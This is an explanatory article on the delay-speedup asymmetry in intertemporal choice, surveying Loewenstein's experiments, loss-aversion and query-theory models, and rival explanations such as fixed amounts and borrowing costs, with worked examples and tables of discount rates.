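# Delay-speedup asymmetry in intertemporal choice

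## What Loewenstein found in 1988

In 1988, the economist George Loewenstein reported that people ask for more money to put off a reward they expect now than they will pay to bring the same reward forward from a later date. This pattern is called the delay-speedup asymmetry. It is a finding about intertemporal choice, which economists and psychologists define as choice between outcomes that arrive at different times.

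Loewenstein told some respondents that they would receive a new video recorder that day, and asked how much money would make up for waiting a year. He told others that they would receive the recorder in a year, and asked how much they would pay to have it immediately. Both questions measure the value of having the same recorder a year earlier. *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the field by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), reports that respondents wanted an average of $126 to accept the delay but would pay an average of only $54 to avoid it.

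Online shoppers face both questions every day. Malkoc (2006), in *When should I have it?*, describes two people who have each bought a DVD. One expects it tomorrow and can save on shipping by waiting three days longer. The other expects it in four days and can pay extra to get it tomorrow. Both buyers face essentially the same trade of money against time and differ only in the delivery date they originally expect.

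### Discounting and the implied rate

Most people would rather have a sum of money today than the same sum in a year. Economists call this discounting: the later sum counts for less than its face value. To find out how much less, a researcher looks for a sooner amount and a later amount that a person regards as equally good. The implied discount rate is the yearly interest rate r that turns the first into the second:

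r = (later / sooner)^(1/years) − 1

Someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $150 in a year has an implied annual rate of 50%. Indifference between $100 today and $225 in two years implies the same rate, because the interest compounds. Over a short wait, even a small premium can imply a high annual rate. If a person wants $22 in a month in place of $20 now, the rate is 10% a month, which compounds to 214% a year.

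Authors use different terms for r. Scholten and Read (2013), in *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, call it an interest rate and use "discount rate" for the percentage by which the person discounts the later sum, which is 33% for $100 sooner and $150 later.

Scholten and Read point out that, on a rational-choice analysis of choices about money, r should equal the interest rate the person faces elsewhere, which for many people is the bank's rate or the rate on a mortgage. Rates of 50% or 100% are therefore already odd. But a very impatient person could still be consistent, applying one high rate to every question about the same sums and dates. Loewenstein found that people's answers to such questions implied different rates.

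### Why standard theory predicts a single rate

The standard account of intertemporal choice is discounted utility theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson set out in a five-page article in 1937. A person choosing between plans adds up the well-being that each plan yields in each year and gives later years less weight:

U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1+ρ) + u(c₂)/(1+ρ)² + …

Here c₀ is consumption this year, c₁ is consumption next year, and so on. The function u converts consumption into well-being, and ρ is the person's rate of time preference, the rate at which future well-being loses weight. The rate r applies to amounts of money and ρ to well-being, so the two need not be equal. Someone who expects to be much richer next year may demand a high r even if their ρ is low. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists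 adopted the model anyway, largely for its simplicity.

The prediction about delay and speedup comes from an assumption that rarely gets much attention, which Frederick and colleagues call integration. A person who follows the theory compares their total consumption over time with and without the offer, rather than judging the offer by itself.

In a choice between $100 today and $200 in a year, A is the person's whole future with an extra $100 today, and B is their whole future with an extra $200 in a year. Someone who expects the $100 and is offered $200 in a year instead compares the same two futures as someone who expects the $200 and is offered $100 today instead. If U(B) is larger than U(A), the first person accepts the offer, the second declines it, and both end up with B, so the date each person originally expected doesn't affect the outcome.

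Changing the shape of the discount function doesn't explain the asymmetry either. Much of the research on intertemporal choice concerns hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate is higher over short waits and lower over long ones. This replaces the powers of 1+ρ with another function of the delay. The new function still has no term for what the person was expecting, so on its own it leaves the two answers equal.

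Frederick and colleagues find integrating in this way compelling as advice but suspect that it is often too hard to do, because people may have no well-formed plan for future consumption and may be unwilling to recompute one at every choice. A person without such a plan needs something else to compare an offer with.

### Three frames

In *Frames of Mind in Intertemporal Choice*, Loewenstein (1988) proposed that the asymmetry depends on a reference point, the state that a person treats as normal and measures gains and losses from. He took the idea from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published in 1979 to explain why people choose differently between the same gambles when the wording changes, and applied it to choices about time.

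The test required questions that differed only in the reference point. In a delay frame, the person expects the outcome at the earlier date and is asked about postponing it. In a speedup frame, the person expects it at the later date and is asked about bringing it forward. In a neutral frame, the person compares the two dates without being told to expect either.

Scholten and Read illustrate the difference between the first two frames with a pair of choices. A person has $100 coming today and can exchange it for $200 in a year. Suppose the person is indifferent, so that $200 is the least that would make the wait acceptable. The implied rate is 100%. Now suppose the same person has $200 coming in a year and can take $100 today instead. A consistent person would be indifferent again, but people typically keep the $200. They will give up some of the money to get it a year sooner, but not half.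 If $160 today were the least the person would accept, the implied rate in the speedup frame would be 25%.

Loewenstein reasoned that a person who must wait for something expected today experiences the delay as a loss and, because losses weigh more than gains, demands more money to wait. A person paying to get something sooner experiences the payment as the loss, so they will pay less. The neutral frame involves neither loss, so the implied discount rate should be highest for delay questions, lower for neutral questions, and lowest for speedup questions.

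### The experiments

Loewenstein ran three experiments. In the first, respondents made hypothetical choices between immediate and delayed consumption, and Loewenstein elicited their preferences by three methods, one for each frame. The final consumption options were the same under all three methods, so discounted utility theory predicts similar discount rates. Malkoc places the video recorder questions in this study. Respondents who expected the recorder at once wanted an average of $126 to wait a year, 2.3 times the $54 that those expecting it in a year would pay on average to get it at once. Yearly discount rates, unlike this ratio, can't be calculated without knowing what the recorder was worth to each respondent.

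The recorder prices support the prediction that people apply a higher discount rate to delay than to speedup. Participants were not asked a neutral question about the recorder, so the prices cannot show whether the neutral rate falls between the two. For the three methods together, Loewenstein reports only that preferences differed in a way consistent with a reference point model.

Because of the gap between the two prices, whoever sets the original delivery date can in effect decide when a person gets the recorder. Suppose getting it a year earlier is priced at $100. A person who expects it today and wants $126 to wait a year will turn down $100. A person who expects it in a year and would pay at most $54 to get it now will not pay $100. Both keep the original date, as they would at any price between $54 and $126.

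In the recorder questions, participants named a selling price in one frame and a buying price in the other. People who are used to bargaining open high when they sell and low when they buy, and that habit alone could have produced a gap. The asymmetry appeared again in Loewenstein's second experiment. According to Malkoc, that experiment used the same procedure in both frames, a series of choices between pairs of options, so nobody had to name a price.

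In the third experiment, Loewenstein had respondents make real choices about gift certificates, so their decisions affected what they received. In a hypothetical exchange, people can demand a large sum for waiting without consequence. With a real certificate at stake, someone who demands more than they would accept risks missing a worthwhile exchange. *Frames of Mind in Intertemporal Choice* presents this study, like the second, as extending and replicating the first. The third experiment is the most important of the three for anyone who suspects that the asymmetry occurs only in hypothetical choices.

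Loewenstein studied rewards, but other researchers soon asked the same questions about payments. Frederick and colleagues cite two studies that found the opposite pattern, with respondents demanding more to bring a payment forward than they would pay to put it off. Scholten and Read illustrate this with a person who owes $100 today and would be just willing to pay $120 in a year instead, a rate of 20%. If the same person owes $120 in a year and can settle the debt for $100 today, they will typically choose to pay later. The delay frame therefore yields the higher rate for rewards and the lower rate for payments, so it does not make people more impatient in general.

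### A framing effect

In *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1992) listed ways in which people's choices depart from discounted utility theory, including the delay-speedup asymmetry. They argued that the two pairs of choices are different representations of the same underlying options, so the preferences "constitute a classic framing effect, which is inconsistent with any normative theory".

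A normative theory is a theory of how people ought to choose, and a framing effect is a change in choice caused by how the options are described rather than by the options themselves. The word "any" matters because most of the other departures on such lists conflict with discounted utility theory but could be sensible under some other theory. For example, people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. That violates Samuelson's formula, but $10 and $1,000 are different amounts, and a theory could allow different rates for them. In contrast, $100 today and $200 in a year are the same two outcomes whichever one the person was expecting, so any theory that ranks outcomes must rank them the same way in both cases.

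(The recorder prices are a slightly looser case. A person who gets the recorder today starts out a little better off than a person who must wait for it, and people who are better off may ask more for the same thing. But a year's use of a video recorder is a tiny part of anyone's wealth, far too small to more than double the price.)

Frederick and colleagues are more forgiving of departures from the theory in general. They write that people who see their own pattern of choices laid out do not regard it as a mistake, and probably have not made one. Part of their evidence is that the difference in discount rates between small and large sums grows when the same respondents judge both in close succession. If people thought the difference was an error, they would presumably shrink it once they could see it. Similarly, most people in one study preferred a rising wage to a falling one with the same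 total, even after the researchers explained that the falling wage, with suitable saving, would let them consume more every year.

These are good reasons for doubting that discounted utility theory is the right standard. They do less to defend the delay-speedup asymmetry, because a rising wage and a falling wage are different options, while the delay and speedup versions of a choice describe the same options. To defend the asymmetry in the same way, one would have to argue that the options do differ, because people are disappointed when an expected reward fails to arrive today but not when nobody had promised it for today. This argument has some merit when people have long expected the reward and made plans around it. A family that has cleared a week for a holiday, for example, loses more from a postponement than the delay itself. The argument is much harder to believe for a questionnaire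 respondent who was told only a minute earlier to expect a hypothetical video recorder.

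## Explanations from loss aversion: losing the reward or losing time

Loewenstein's explanation relies on loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, which economists write as a multiplier, λ, greater than 1. If λ is 2, a loss of $20 hurts as much as a gain of $40 pleases. A person whose reward is delayed could be losing the whole reward, the part of its value that the wait destroys, or the time itself. Researchers have built a model on each of these possibilities, and the models predict different prices for the same delay.

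### A loss of value

Suppose a reward is worth 100 to someone now if they get it today, and 80 if they get it in a year. The discount factor is then 0.8. Moving the reward between these dates changes its present value by 0.2 × 100 = 20, whether the move is a delay or a speedup.

Someone who expects the reward today has adapted to having it today. A delay takes away 20, and because losses count double, the person wants a premium of 2 × 0.2 × 100 = 40. Someone who expects the reward in a year has adapted to the wait. A speedup gives this person 20, and because gains carry no multiplier, they will pay at most 0.2 × 100 = 20.

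The same calculation works for cash. Suppose the reward is $100 and the premium arrives with it a year later. A premium worth $40 today then has to be $50, so the person asks for $150 in a year, an implied rate of 50%. In the speedup frame, the person would accept $80 today in place of $100 in a year, a rate of 25%. Over one year, the delay rate is λ times the speedup rate.

This calculation counts the money that changes hands at face value. If the payment for a speedup also counts as a loss, as Loewenstein proposed, a payment of 10 weighs as much as 20, and 10 is the most the person will pay. The price in the neutral frame, where a year is worth 20, then falls between the speedup and delay prices. Without this refinement, the neutral and speedup prices would be equal.

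### The reversal for payments

The same reasoning explains the opposite pattern in payments. Delaying a bill of 100 by a year cuts its burden from 100 to 80. Someone who expects to pay today gains 20 from the delay and will pay up to 20 for it. Someone who expects to pay in a year loses 20 by paying today, and wants 40 off the bill. The implied discount rate is therefore higher for speeding up a payment than for delaying it.

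Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil (1989), in *Discount Rates Inferred from Decisions*, tested all four cases on 204 students of economics and finance. In a matching task, each student filled in the amounts that made two options equally good, for four sums between $40 and $5,000 and four delays between six months and four years. Shelley (1993), in *Outcome Signs, Question Frames, and Discount Rates*, asked 74 students 96 questions each and added a neutral frame. The table shows the average yearly rates from both studies beside the worked example.

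| Question | Worked example (λ = 2) | Benzion and colleagues | Shelley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a receipt | 40 | 27% | 20.0% |
| Receipt, neutral frame | 20 | – | 16.5% |
| Speeding up a receipt | 20 | 17.6% | 15.0% |
| Delaying a payment | 20 | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Payment, neutral frame | 20 | – | 18.1% |
| Speeding up a payment | 40 | 24.1% | 18.1% |

Both studies found the reversal, but the gaps are smaller than a λ of 2 would produce. The delay rate for receipts is about 1.5 times the speedup rate in the first study and 1.3 times in the second. Shelley's neutral rate for payments also differs from the prediction, since it equals the speedup rate when it should be nearer the delay rate.

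In 2010, Scholten and Read's *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs* summarised the four cases in one rule: the discount rate is high when the person receives compensation for the change of date, and low when the person pays it. Loss aversion would produce this pattern, but so would other motives. Benzion and colleagues favoured the idea that people want something extra for any change in their financial position, and also believe that delayed sums carry a hidden risk. Someone who wants extra for any change will ask for more to postpone a receipt and give up less to hasten it, and the same reasoning explains the pattern for bills. The reversal therefore rules out simple impatience about delays, but it does not show that loss aversion is the cause.

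It did change how researchers read older results. Thaler (1981), in *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, had asked people about putting off lottery winnings and traffic fines, and found much higher discount rates for the winnings. Researchers usually concluded that people discount gains more steeply than losses. Shelley pointed out that both questions were about delay. Delay raises the rate for receipts and lowers it for payments, so the frame alone could produce such a gap. Shelley's own data support this. The rate for receipts was nearly twice the rate for payments in the delay frame (20.0% against 10.7%), but slightly lower in the neutral frame (16.5% against 18.1%).

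The same doubt applies to Benzion and Yagil's *Decisions in financial economics* (2002). They compared three groups with different levels of education and economic knowledge, and again found higher discount rates for postponing a receipt than a payment. Scholten and Read set aside the studies with this problem and found that some of the rest showed steeper discounting of gains than of losses, while others, including Loewenstein's, did not show it reliably.

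### A loss of the whole reward

In 1992, Loewenstein and Prelec built the reference point into a general model of discounting and changed what counts as the loss. In their model, the reference point at each date includes everything the person expects to receive or pay at that date. Getting $100 on the day it was due is neither a gain nor a loss, because the person has already adapted to it. Not getting it on that day is a loss of $100, which money at another date has to offset.

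Take someone who, in the neutral frame, is indifferent between $100 today and $150 in a year. The discount factor is 100/150, or about 0.67. Scholten and Read work out what the 1992 model implies for this person in the speedup frame, with λ set at 2.5 and money counted at face value. Giving up the $150 due in a year is a loss of $150 at that date. Its weight today is

2.5 × 0.67 × $150 = $251.25

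So the person would want $251.25 today to give up $150 due in a year. Almost nobody behaves like this. People in speedup experiments generally accept less money to get it sooner.

As in the example, the sum demanded today exceeds the later sum whenever λ times the discount factor is more than 1. When λ is 2.5, this is true for everyone whose discount factor is above 0.4, which means a neutral rate below 150% a year.

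Loewenstein's 1988 formula avoids the problem because it applies λ only to the change in value that comes from moving the reward. For the same person, bringing $150 forward by a year raises its value from $100 to $150, so they will pay up to $50 for the speedup and accept as little as $100 today. If the payment counts as a loss, they will pay only up to $20 and accept no less than $130. The minimum amount they accept can never rise above $150, because getting the money sooner is always an improvement. The formula also gives a more moderate result in the delay frame, where the person would ask for $225 to put off $100 for a year, compared with about $375 under the 1992 model.

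Scholten and Read's second objection is that the 1992 model treats failing to receive an expected $100 as psychologically the same as paying $100 out of pocket. Thaler argued in 1980 that the two feel different. He gave the example of a man who mows his own lawn to save the $8 a neighbour's son would charge, but would refuse $20 to mow the neighbour's identical lawn. The $8 he would have to pay matters more to him than the $20 he fails to earn.

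Another oddity of the 1992 model is that a person suffers a loss even when a parcel comes early, on the later day when it was originally due. It is easier to see why people are upset when a parcel comes late.

### A loss of time

Scholten and Read moved the loss from the reward to the clock. They started from their own tradeoff model, in which people do not discount each option separately. They compare the options directly, setting the extra money against the extra wait:

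m × w(t) = v(larger amount) − v(smaller amount)

Here w(t) is the weight of a wait of length t, v converts money into value, and m depends on the frame. In the neutral frame m is 1. When a receipt comes later than expected or a bill comes sooner, the person loses time and m is greater than 1. When a receipt comes sooner or a bill comes later, the person gains time and m is less than 1.

Suppose that a year's wait weighs as much as $50, so that $100 today matches $150 in a year. If m is 1.9 for lost time, a person who expects $100 today asks for $195 to wait a year. If m is 0.9 for gained time, a person who expects $150 in a year accepts $105 to be paid today instead. Since m is never negative, this second person never asks for more than $150 today.

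To test whether it mattered if the loss was in money or in time, Scholten and Read also built a version of the tradeoff model that applies the multipliers to the forgone money, in a weaker form than in the 1992 model. They then compared seven models on three data sets. Three of the models include the asymmetry: the time version, the money version, and a simplified form of the 1992 model. The comparison left out Loewenstein's 1988 formula, which is unfortunate because that formula also treats a speedup as a gain, the main advantage of the time version.

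The first data set was the 64 average rates from Benzion and colleagues. A flexible model can match random quirks in the data it is fitted to, so Scholten and Read fitted each model to 63 rates, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for all 64. The typical error was 0.04 (four percentage points of interest) for the time version, 0.06 for the money version, 0.07 for the 1992-style model and 0.10 for a single constant rate.

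The informative comparison is between 0.04 and 0.06, because those two models differ only in where the multipliers go. The 1992-style model also doesn't explain why people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, which puts it at a disadvantage here for reasons unrelated to delay and speedup.

### Two new experiments

For the second test, Scholten and Read ran a matching study with a neutral frame. They recruited 280 people in Portugal through a chain of e-mails and analysed data from 190 of them. In the delay frame, participants wanted €204 in half a year to give up €100 now. Under neutral wording ("receiving €100 today is as good as receiving €_____"), the answer was €159. In the speedup frame, participants who expected €100 in half a year would accept €74 today, compared with €70 under neutral wording.

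The time version again had the smallest error (0.20 on a logarithmic scale), but the errors of the 1992-style model (0.23) and the money version (0.24) were only slightly larger. The data were noisy, and even the time version left 48% of the variation unexplained, compared with 19% in the data from the economics students.

Scholten and Read excluded 90 participants who, at least once, took more off a sum for a wait of half a year than for a wait of two years, or more off €100 than off €900. Such answers are hard to make sense of, and the people who gave them may have misunderstood the task. But 81% of the participants who filled in the later amount remained, compared with only 54% of those who filled in the sooner amount. Everyone in the delay frame filled in the later amount and everyone in the speedup frame filled in the sooner one, so the 30 people left in the speedup frame came from a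 much more heavily filtered group than the 53 in the delay frame. Scholten and Read concede that the people they removed may think about such choices differently.

The third test avoided fill-in answers, which can reflect people's bargaining habits. Scholten and Read asked 298 people, some of whom may also have taken part in the matching study, to choose between stated amounts. In such choices, the asymmetry appears as a preference for keeping the original plan. When the choice was between receiving €85 today and €115 in half a year, 35% chose to wait in the delay frame, 42% in the neutral frame and 59% in the speedup frame. When the same sums were bills, 83% of those who expected to pay at once chose to pay €85 today, compared with 64% of those who expected to pay later.

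The results matched the prediction for seven of the eight pairs of amounts. The exception was a choice between €280 today and €895 in two years, where slightly more people waited in the delay frame (74%) than in the speedup frame (71%).

The time version also did better than the money version in this comparison, but only by 0.40 to 0.43. The fitted multipliers are a better argument for it. In both new experiments, the money version fitted best when disappointments affected people slightly less than pleasant surprises did, which is the reverse of loss aversion. In the time version, lost time had a larger effect than gained time, as loss aversion predicts.

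### Where the neutral frame falls

Only a neutral frame can show whether the delay frame raises the discount rate, the speedup frame lowers it, or both. Loss aversion implies that most of the shift from the neutral rate should occur in the frame that involves the loss.

Shelley's payment rates contradict this. Postponing a bill, which is the pleasant change, lowered the rate from a neutral 18.1% to 10.7%, while bringing it forward left the rate at 18.1%. Scholten and Read attribute this to the wording of the neutral question, in which Shelley told people that they owed a debt in a given number of years and asked what that debt was worth to them now. They argue that someone who reads this expects to pay later, so it is effectively a speedup question. If they are right, the study has no neutral rate for payments, and the two rates of 18.1% should match because both measure speedup.

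Their own neutral wording avoids that fault, but its results were mixed. For receipts in the matching study, the neutral answers fell between the delay and speedup answers, but for payments they mostly did not. People who owed €100 now would pay €140 in half a year to postpone it, compared with €123 under neutral wording, although a gain of time should have made them offer less than the neutral amount. The same happened in three of the four payment questions in the delay frame.

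In the matching study, the fitted multiplier for lost time was 1.91, clearly above 1, while the multiplier for gained time was 0.87, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1. In the choice study, the multipliers were 1.62 and 0.72, and both differed reliably from 1. The neutral frame in that study fell between the other two for every pair of payments. The evidence that people overweight lost time is therefore stronger than the evidence that they underweight gained time.

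### Longer delays

Scholten and Read also found that the asymmetry shrinks as the delay grows. In their matching study, the answers for €100 over half a year imply yearly rates of 316% in the delay frame and 80% in the speedup frame. Over two years, the rates are 91% and 28%. The rates from Benzion and colleagues also converge as the delay grows from six months to four years.

The tradeoff model explains this by diminishing sensitivity to time. A second year of waiting adds less weight than the first, so over longer delays the multiplier applies to less weight per year. The money version also predicts convergence, but too much of it. Fitted to the 1989 data, it implies that the asymmetry for receipts should have vanished at four years, and it had not. A fixed penalty for any change of plan would also produce some convergence, since the same penalty spread over more years adds less to the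 yearly rate.

The choice study only half agrees. There the asymmetry shrank with delay for receipts and grew for payments, and the time version predicted neither.

*The Unified Tradeoff Model* (Scholten, Walters and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly everyone wants gains as soon as possible, but that people divide almost equally over whether to take a loss now or later. Some would rather get a bill or a medical examination over with, which the 2013 model cannot explain because it counts every postponed bill as time gained. The 2024 model adds a "time bias", a fixed liking or dislike for waiting, however long the wait, and for losses it can be either. An average discount rate for payments, such as those in the table above, can therefore combine people who would pay to postpone a bill with people who would pay to settle it sooner.

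## Explanations from the order of thoughts, the question format and borrowing costs

Models based on loss aversion quantify the extra weight people give to losses but do not describe the thinking that produces it. Query theory is an attempt to describe that thinking. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan first developed it to explain why owners value objects more highly than buyers do.

### Reasons for the expected option come first

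In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) applied query theory to delay and speedup. On their account, a person who could postpone a gift certificate asks why they should take it now and why they should wait for more, one question at a time, starting with the option they already expect. Recalling the first set of reasons makes the second set harder to recall, so the person has more reasons for the expected option and leans towards it. Memory researchers call this effect on recall output interference, and also see it when people who have recalled part of a memorised list struggle to recall the rest.

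In the first of three online experiments, 176 people made choices about Amazon gift certificates. Half were told they might receive a $50 certificate that day, which they could exchange for a larger one in three months. The others were told they might receive a $75 certificate in three months, which they could exchange for a smaller one that day. One participant, picked at random beforehand, received a certificate. Before choosing, everyone typed their thoughts, and later marked each one as favouring now, later or neither.

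In the delay frame, people wanted an average premium of about 31% to wait three months, so $50 that day was worth about $65 later. In the speedup frame, the premium was about 15%, so $75 later was worth about $65 that day. These premiums compound to yearly rates of 194% and 75%.

The thoughts differed between the frames as query theory predicts. Reasons for taking the certificate at once came earlier in the delay frame than in the speedup frame, and made up a larger share of thoughts (39% compared with 28%). People who had more of these thoughts, and had them earlier, also discounted more steeply (a correlation of 0.54). But when Weber and colleagues adjusted statistically for the thoughts, the effect of the frame fell by only about a quarter.

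People may also list thoughts to justify a choice they have already made. In the second experiment, Weber and colleagues therefore controlled the order of thoughts. They asked 112 people to list reasons for each option separately, and half had to start with the option they did not expect. When people started with the expected option, the premiums were 37% in the delay frame and 12% in the speedup frame. In the reversed order, they were 25% and 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. The certificates and expected dates were the same in both orders, so this is the best evidence that the order of thoughts affects the choice.

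The third experiment tested memory directly. After 89 people had made their choices, about half saw 20 short sentences and decided as fast as they could whether each was a reason someone had given in a decision like theirs. Some sentences favoured taking the certificate now ("waiting is bad"), some favoured taking it later ("good things come to those who wait"), and the rest came from unrelated decisions. People in the delay frame were faster to recognise reasons to take it now, while those in the speedup frame were faster to recognise reasons to wait (p = 0.027).

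This is weaker evidence than the second experiment. The memory test came after the choice, so people may have found it easier to recognise reasons for the option they had just picked. Weber and colleagues also concede that difficulty switching between tasks could produce the same pattern.

### The same account for payments

Query theory also offers an explanation for the reversal in payments. Someone who expects to pay a fine today thinks first of reasons to pay today. This order of thoughts lowers the discount rate for payments, because wanting to pay now means discounting little or not at all. The same order raises the discount rate for receipts, because wanting a reward now means discounting steeply.

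Appelt, Hardisty and Weber (2011), in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*, tested this with hypothetical gift certificates and parking fines, using the same $50, $75 and three months. Among the 607 people in their first analysis, the premium for waiting to receive a certificate was 32% in the delay frame and 25% in the speedup frame. For fines, people in the delay frame would pay nothing extra on average to postpone, while those in the speedup frame valued a three-month postponement at about 15%. The frame had a modest effect on receipts (0.25 standard deviations) and a larger one on payments (0.63).

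For both receipts and payments, the thoughts people listed about acting now were more prominent in the delay frame. Adjusting for these thoughts removed about two thirds of the frame's effect for receipts, but only about an eighth for payments, where the asymmetry is larger.

People facing a fine also thought more about paying now, whichever date they expected to pay. Appelt and colleagues suggest that losses make the expected option feel stronger. If so, the frame should have shifted thoughts more for fines than for certificates, but it shifted them slightly less. A simpler explanation is that many people like to get a bill over with.

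Their second study reversed the order in which participants listed their thoughts. The table shows the premiums for a three-month wait beside those from the 2007 experiment, all converted from the published averages.

| Choice | Listing order | Delay frame | Speedup frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, Weber and colleagues | Expected option first | 37% | 12% |
| | Other option first | 25% | 20% |
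| Certificate, Appelt and colleagues | Expected option first | 31% | 16% |
| | Other option first | 25% | 23% |
| Fine, Appelt and colleagues | Expected option first | −1% | 11% |
| | Other option first | 8% | 14% |

The asymmetry almost disappeared again for certificates but only halved for fines. With 33 to 41 people in each group, the drop for fines could easily be due to chance. Appelt and colleagues excluded 338 of their 617 recruits, 182 of them for failing an attention check. They report similar but weaker patterns when they included the people they had judged careless.

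Reversing the order almost completely reversed the thoughts, so that thoughts about acting now became more prominent in the speedup frame. Yet choices did not reverse in any of the three comparisons. Both research teams suggest that people may silently think of the expected option first, whatever the instructions. The frame may also affect choices in some other way.

### What people look at

Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, recorded what people look at before they choose. They hid the two amounts and two dates behind boxes on a screen, and each box opened only while the mouse pointer was over it. The 193 participants made 36 choices, half in each frame, between sums of $15 to $85 up to six weeks away.

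About half the participants were comparative searchers, who moved from one amount to the other and from one date to the other. The rest were integrative searchers, who tended to read the amount and date of one option together. Comparative searchers were more patient overall and chose the later reward more often in the speedup frame than in the delay frame. The frame had no detectable effect on integrative searchers.

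This pattern fits Scholten and Read's tradeoff model, in which people weigh the extra money against the extra wait. People who compare the dates directly will notice that one is later than expected, while those who form an overall impression of each option have less reason to notice it.

To test whether search style causes the difference, Reeck and colleagues ran a second experiment with 207 people, in which boxes opened one second late after moves that didn't fit the search style being encouraged. Only six people guessed the purpose of the delay. Those steered towards comparison were more patient. They would have needed $820 today to give up $1,000 in a month, compared with $725 for the others. But across all choices, the frame affected both groups about equally. It had a larger effect on the comparison group only in the choices where people had searched as encouraged. Participants' own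 behaviour determined which choices those were, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

Reeck, Figner and colleagues (2021), in *Framing the Future First*, scanned the brains of 20 people making such choices and used the data from 19. The hippocampus, the amygdala and the anterior insula were more active in the delay frame. The hippocampus helps people remember and imagine events, so the researchers suggest that people picture the sooner reward more vividly when they expect it. They acknowledge that the activity could also reflect the effort of imagining the later reward, and that brain data alone cannot establish the mechanism. In this small group, the frame did not change choices overall, but it did when the sooner reward was available immediately.

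*Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) describes a different imaging study that linked the framing effect to the amygdala for gains and to the putamen for losses. This difference fits query theory a little less well, because the theory describes a single process for both. Still, one process can draw on different brain regions when its subject matter differs.

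### The amount that stays fixed

Delay and speedup questions usually differ in which amount they fix, as well as in what the person expects. A delay question fixes the sooner amount and asks how large the later one must be, while a speedup question fixes the later amount and asks how small the sooner one may be. Sawicki and Białek (2016), in *Side Effects in Time Discounting Procedures*, proposed that people treat the fixed amount as something they already have and try to get as much as possible in exchange for it.

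They tested this on 283 people, using gains and fines and delays of one, six and 24 months. Half the participants read a story that set up an expectation, such as one in which a $5,000 donation is due immediately but an investment fund offers to pay it later with interest. The other half read a neutral story about a sum payable in either of two ways. Everyone then made a series of choices in which one amount stayed at $5,000 and the other rose or fell depending on their answers. In the neutral groups, chance determined whether the sooner or the later amount stayed fixed.

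Sawicki and Białek scored each person from 0 to 1, with lower scores for steeper discounting. After the neutral story about a gain, the average score was 0.55 with the sooner amount fixed and 0.68 with the later amount fixed. The stories that set up an expectation produced a gap of about the same size (0.63 and 0.74). The researchers concluded that fixing an amount has the same effect as telling people what to expect.

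For gains, however, the scoring method could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose a person with no delay-speedup asymmetry values $3,400 now as much as $5,000 later. When the later amount is fixed, this person's score is 3,400/5,000, or 0.68. At the same rate, $5,000 now is worth about $7,350 later. When the sooner amount is fixed, the score falls from 1 to 0 as the later sum rises from $5,000 to $10,000, so the same person scores 0.53. The difference of 0.15 is roughly the gap in the neutral groups.

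The results for fines are better evidence, because the scoring biases them against the hypothesis. It lowers the score when the sooner amount is fixed, yet the neutral groups scored higher in that case (0.89 against 0.79), a difference that was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.074).

Scholten and Read's matching study suggests that the fixed amount plays a smaller role. Under neutral wording, the answers for €100 over half a year imply yearly rates of 153% with the sooner amount fixed and 104% with the later amount fixed. When people also expected the fixed amount, the rates moved further apart, to 316% and 80%. The asymmetry also appears when people choose between two stated amounts with neither fixed, as in the 2017 search experiment, so the matching format may widen the gap but is not necessary for it.

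### Prices to accept and prices to pay

The two questions also differ in who pays. For a reward, people state what payment they would accept for a delay and what they would pay for a speedup. In studies of ownership, people who have just received an object such as a mug typically ask more to part with it than others will pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. The delay-speedup asymmetry looks like the same effect, with an earlier date in place of the object. With bills, people instead pay for a delay and are paid for a speedup, and the asymmetry is reversed too.

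Bargaining could explain part of the gap between such prices, but the asymmetry also appeared when Weber and colleagues set the certificate amounts by a method that rewards truthful answers. In such methods, a random draw fixes the offer and the person's answer determines only whether they take it, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

Calling the asymmetry an endowment effect does not explain it, because the endowment effect needs an explanation too. The usual explanation is loss aversion. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed another, query theory, which Weber and colleagues report has explained the endowment effect and even been used to eliminate it.

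### Borrowing and lending

According to economists, the asymmetry for receipts and its reversal for payments could arise without any unusual psychology, because banks charge more for loans than they pay on savings. Suppose a person can borrow at 20% and save at 5%. If $1,000 due today arrives a year late, they may have to borrow to cover their spending, so they ask for $1,200. If $1,000 due in a year arrives today, they can only put it in savings, so they accept no less than about $952. Paying a bill early may also require a loan, while postponing one leaves the money in savings.

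In *Discount Rates Inferred from Decisions*, Benzion and colleagues tested an explanation of this type, which they called market segmentation, and found it inadequate, but Benzion and Yagil later reported signs of it. They also found that people with more education and more knowledge of economics gave rates closer to real market rates, so some people may have bank rates in mind when they answer.

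However, borrowing costs can make the expected date matter only to someone who has already promised the money to someone else, such as a landlord, because the date changes neither the options nor the bank's rates. Participants who first hear of a reward during an experiment have made no such promises.

The borrowing-cost explanation is even harder to accept for goods, because Loewenstein also found the asymmetry with video recorders, which nobody can deposit in a savings account. Wang and Monterosso describe a similar result for a tech device, where people discounted much more steeply when asked about delaying delivery than about speeding it up. Someone waiting for a recorder could borrow money to buy another today and sell the first when it arrives, but few people would think of this when answering a questionnaire.

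The listing experiments are the most direct evidence against the borrowing-cost explanation. The order in which people list their reasons doesn't change what they pay to borrow. If borrowing costs produced the asymmetry, it should have been equally large whether people listed the reasons for waiting first or second.

### Rivals of loss aversion and accounts of it

Of these explanations, only borrowing costs would make loss aversion unnecessary, and that explanation fits the evidence worst. The fixed-amount explanation is about where the reference point comes from, and Sawicki and Białek accept that either loss aversion or query theory could explain how that reference point produces the asymmetry.

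Weber and colleagues present query theory as an account of how loss aversion comes about. Prospect theory describes people as choosing as if losses weighed more than gains, and thinking of more reasons for one option than for the other would make them choose that way. Weber and colleagues do reject one version of loss aversion, in which giving up an immediate reward simply hurts more than gaining one pleases. They argue that if this were the whole explanation, the order in which people list reasons should make no difference.

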